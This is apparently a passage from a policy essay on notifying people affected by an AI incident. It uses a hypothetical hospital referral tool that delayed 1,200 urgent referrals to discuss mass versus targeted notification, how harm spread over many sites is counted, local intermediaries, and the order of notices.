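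Writing to everyone is right when checking the referrals would take longer than the sickest patients can safely wait, and when patients can help identify who needs attention first. Both are true here if rereading the referrals would take ten days. A patient whose chest pain is getting worse will notice in that time, though one with a suspected tumour may not notice any change. The message could tell patients that the tool wrongly delayed about one referral in 33, that a clinician is checking theirs, and that they should call a given number if their symptoms have worsened and otherwise wait for the result.

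If clinicians could finish in two days, the group should wait and contact only the 1,200. An organisation should also avoid notifying everyone when recipients cannot tell whether the fault affected them. A lender that wrongly refused 3% of its applicants would do better to reconsider every refusal itself than to send 40,000 people a letter saying they "may" have been refused in error.

The group can easily shorten the list by removing the referrals that the tool marked urgent, since none of them can be among the 1,200. If there were 10,000 of those, 30,000 patients would remain, and 96% of the letters would still go to the wrong people. It would help more to read the riskiest referrals first, such as those that mention a lump or unexplained bleeding.

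### Harm spread across many hospitals

If 40 hospitals used the same tool and it wrongly downgraded 30 referrals at each, the total would still be 1,200, but each hospital would see only a few strange delays and might blame a staff shortage. Perhaps nobody would find the fault by day 20, or at all.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered technical failures at a cloud provider, which engineers watch closely, so monitoring may well miss a larger share of the harm that a referral tool does in ordinary use. Complaints from patients may not reveal what monitoring misses, because each patient knows about only one late appointment.

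Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model, spread across many people or many separate deployments, is one incident or several. The answer can decide whether anyone has to report it. Suppose a law required notice whenever medical software gave wrong results to more than 100 patients. If each hospital counted separately, a product that failed 30 patients at each of 40 hospitals would not reach the threshold at any of them, although it had failed 1,200 people. A legislature could avoid this by applying the threshold to all the patients affected by one version of a product and making the developer responsible for the count.

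EU law already counts together some harms that occur in different member states. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) quotes a definition of "widespread infringement" that includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. But the definition covers only breaches of laws that protect individuals' interests. The same practice at 40 hospitals in one country would also not meet the three-state requirement.

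Pesticide incident reporting offers a model for collecting scattered evidence. Pesticides can poison the workers who spray them and people far away who eat the crop, so no single organisation sees all the harm. Wei and Heim describe a US reporting network that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. They suggest that AI may also need separate reporting channels for different groups, with a way to pass information between them.

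Extra channels can be useful even when one channel supplies most of the reports. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7%. Family doctors could be an extra channel for the referral tool, because a doctor who has sent the same hospital 20 referrals is better placed than any patient to notice that two urgent ones have gone missing.

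Some victims can't be identified even with perfect records. If hiring software unfairly marks down older applicants, the employer can find out whose scores the software lowered but often can't tell which of them would otherwise have got the job. The employer should write to all of these applicants and admit that it doesn't know which of them lost the job because of the fault.

### Telling a town

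When an incident affects a place, local bodies can inform people there without a list of names. A health authority can contact clinics and care homes, a school can message parents, a local paper can tell its readers, and a mayor can call a meeting where people can ask questions. Each reaches different people, so the hospital group might use all four to publicise the dates of the fault and a telephone number in case some of its letters don't arrive, but none of them should name patients.

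A mayor can warn residents about a danger without anyone's permission, but can't accept an apology or settle a claim on behalf of a family whose child has died. A letter to a whole town, like Sam Altman's to Tumbler Ridge, may be a decent way to address a community, but it doesn't replace a conversation with each bereaved family, because the families may not want the same things as one another or as their politicians.

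Local leaders can also have reasons to keep quiet. The mayor may have bought the faulty system, the school may be the deployer, and the health authority may have approved the hospital's contract. A company should tell at least two bodies, including one that had no part in the incident. Choosing these bodies in advance also helps, and American chemical law does this with its local committees. A hospital group, its health authority and local patients' groups could agree on who will receive a warning and how the recipients will pass it on, including to people who don't speak the main local language.

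### What order to tell people in

The hospital group could tell the health authority and the affected patients on the same day, and the public a day later. Officials would have no chance to withhold the report, and patients would hear privately before the news became public, but the authority couldn't check the letters first. The group would also need a complete list of affected patients. If it had to reread every referral to make one, it would have to wait until day 31 or write to all 40,000 patients. Reporters may get one of the 1,200 letters within hours, so the group should have its public statement ready before it posts the letters.

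The group could instead notify people in stages as it learns more. On day 20 it would switch the tool off and call the developer and the health authority. On day 21 a doctor who knows the case would speak to each of the three seriously ill patients or their families. Over the next ten days staff would phone each of the other patients as soon as a clinician found the mistake in their referral. The group would publish a short statement in the first few days and a full account once it understood the cause.

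Patients hear sooner if the group contacts them in stages. If the clinicians find about 120 wrong referrals a day from day 21 to day 30, and each patient is contacted the same day, the average patient hears five and a half days after the group discovered the fault. If the group waits for the full list and contacts everyone on day 31, each patient hears after 11 days. Starting with the riskiest referrals would shorten the wait for those who most need an appointment.

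Staged notices also have drawbacks. Many patients will hear about the fault on the news before they know whether it affects them. An early estimate of 900 that later becomes 1,200 can look like a cover-up, even if the group was honest throughout. The group may also say it is still investigating and then never follow up. Each notice should therefore state what the group doesn't yet know and give a date for the next one. OpenAI's rolling notices rightly started with the most serious cases, but organisations still waiting to hear had no date by which to expect a notice.

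The parties also need to agree on when to go public. The Australian documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. A regulator could set a time with the company, as long as the regulator could delay the announcement only briefly and could not delay the calls to patients.

By day 30 the group will still not have reached some of the 1,200, because people move house, change their numbers or ignore calls they don't recognise. It should keep a list of the people it hasn't reached and ask their family doctors to help, since any of them may still need an urgent appointment.
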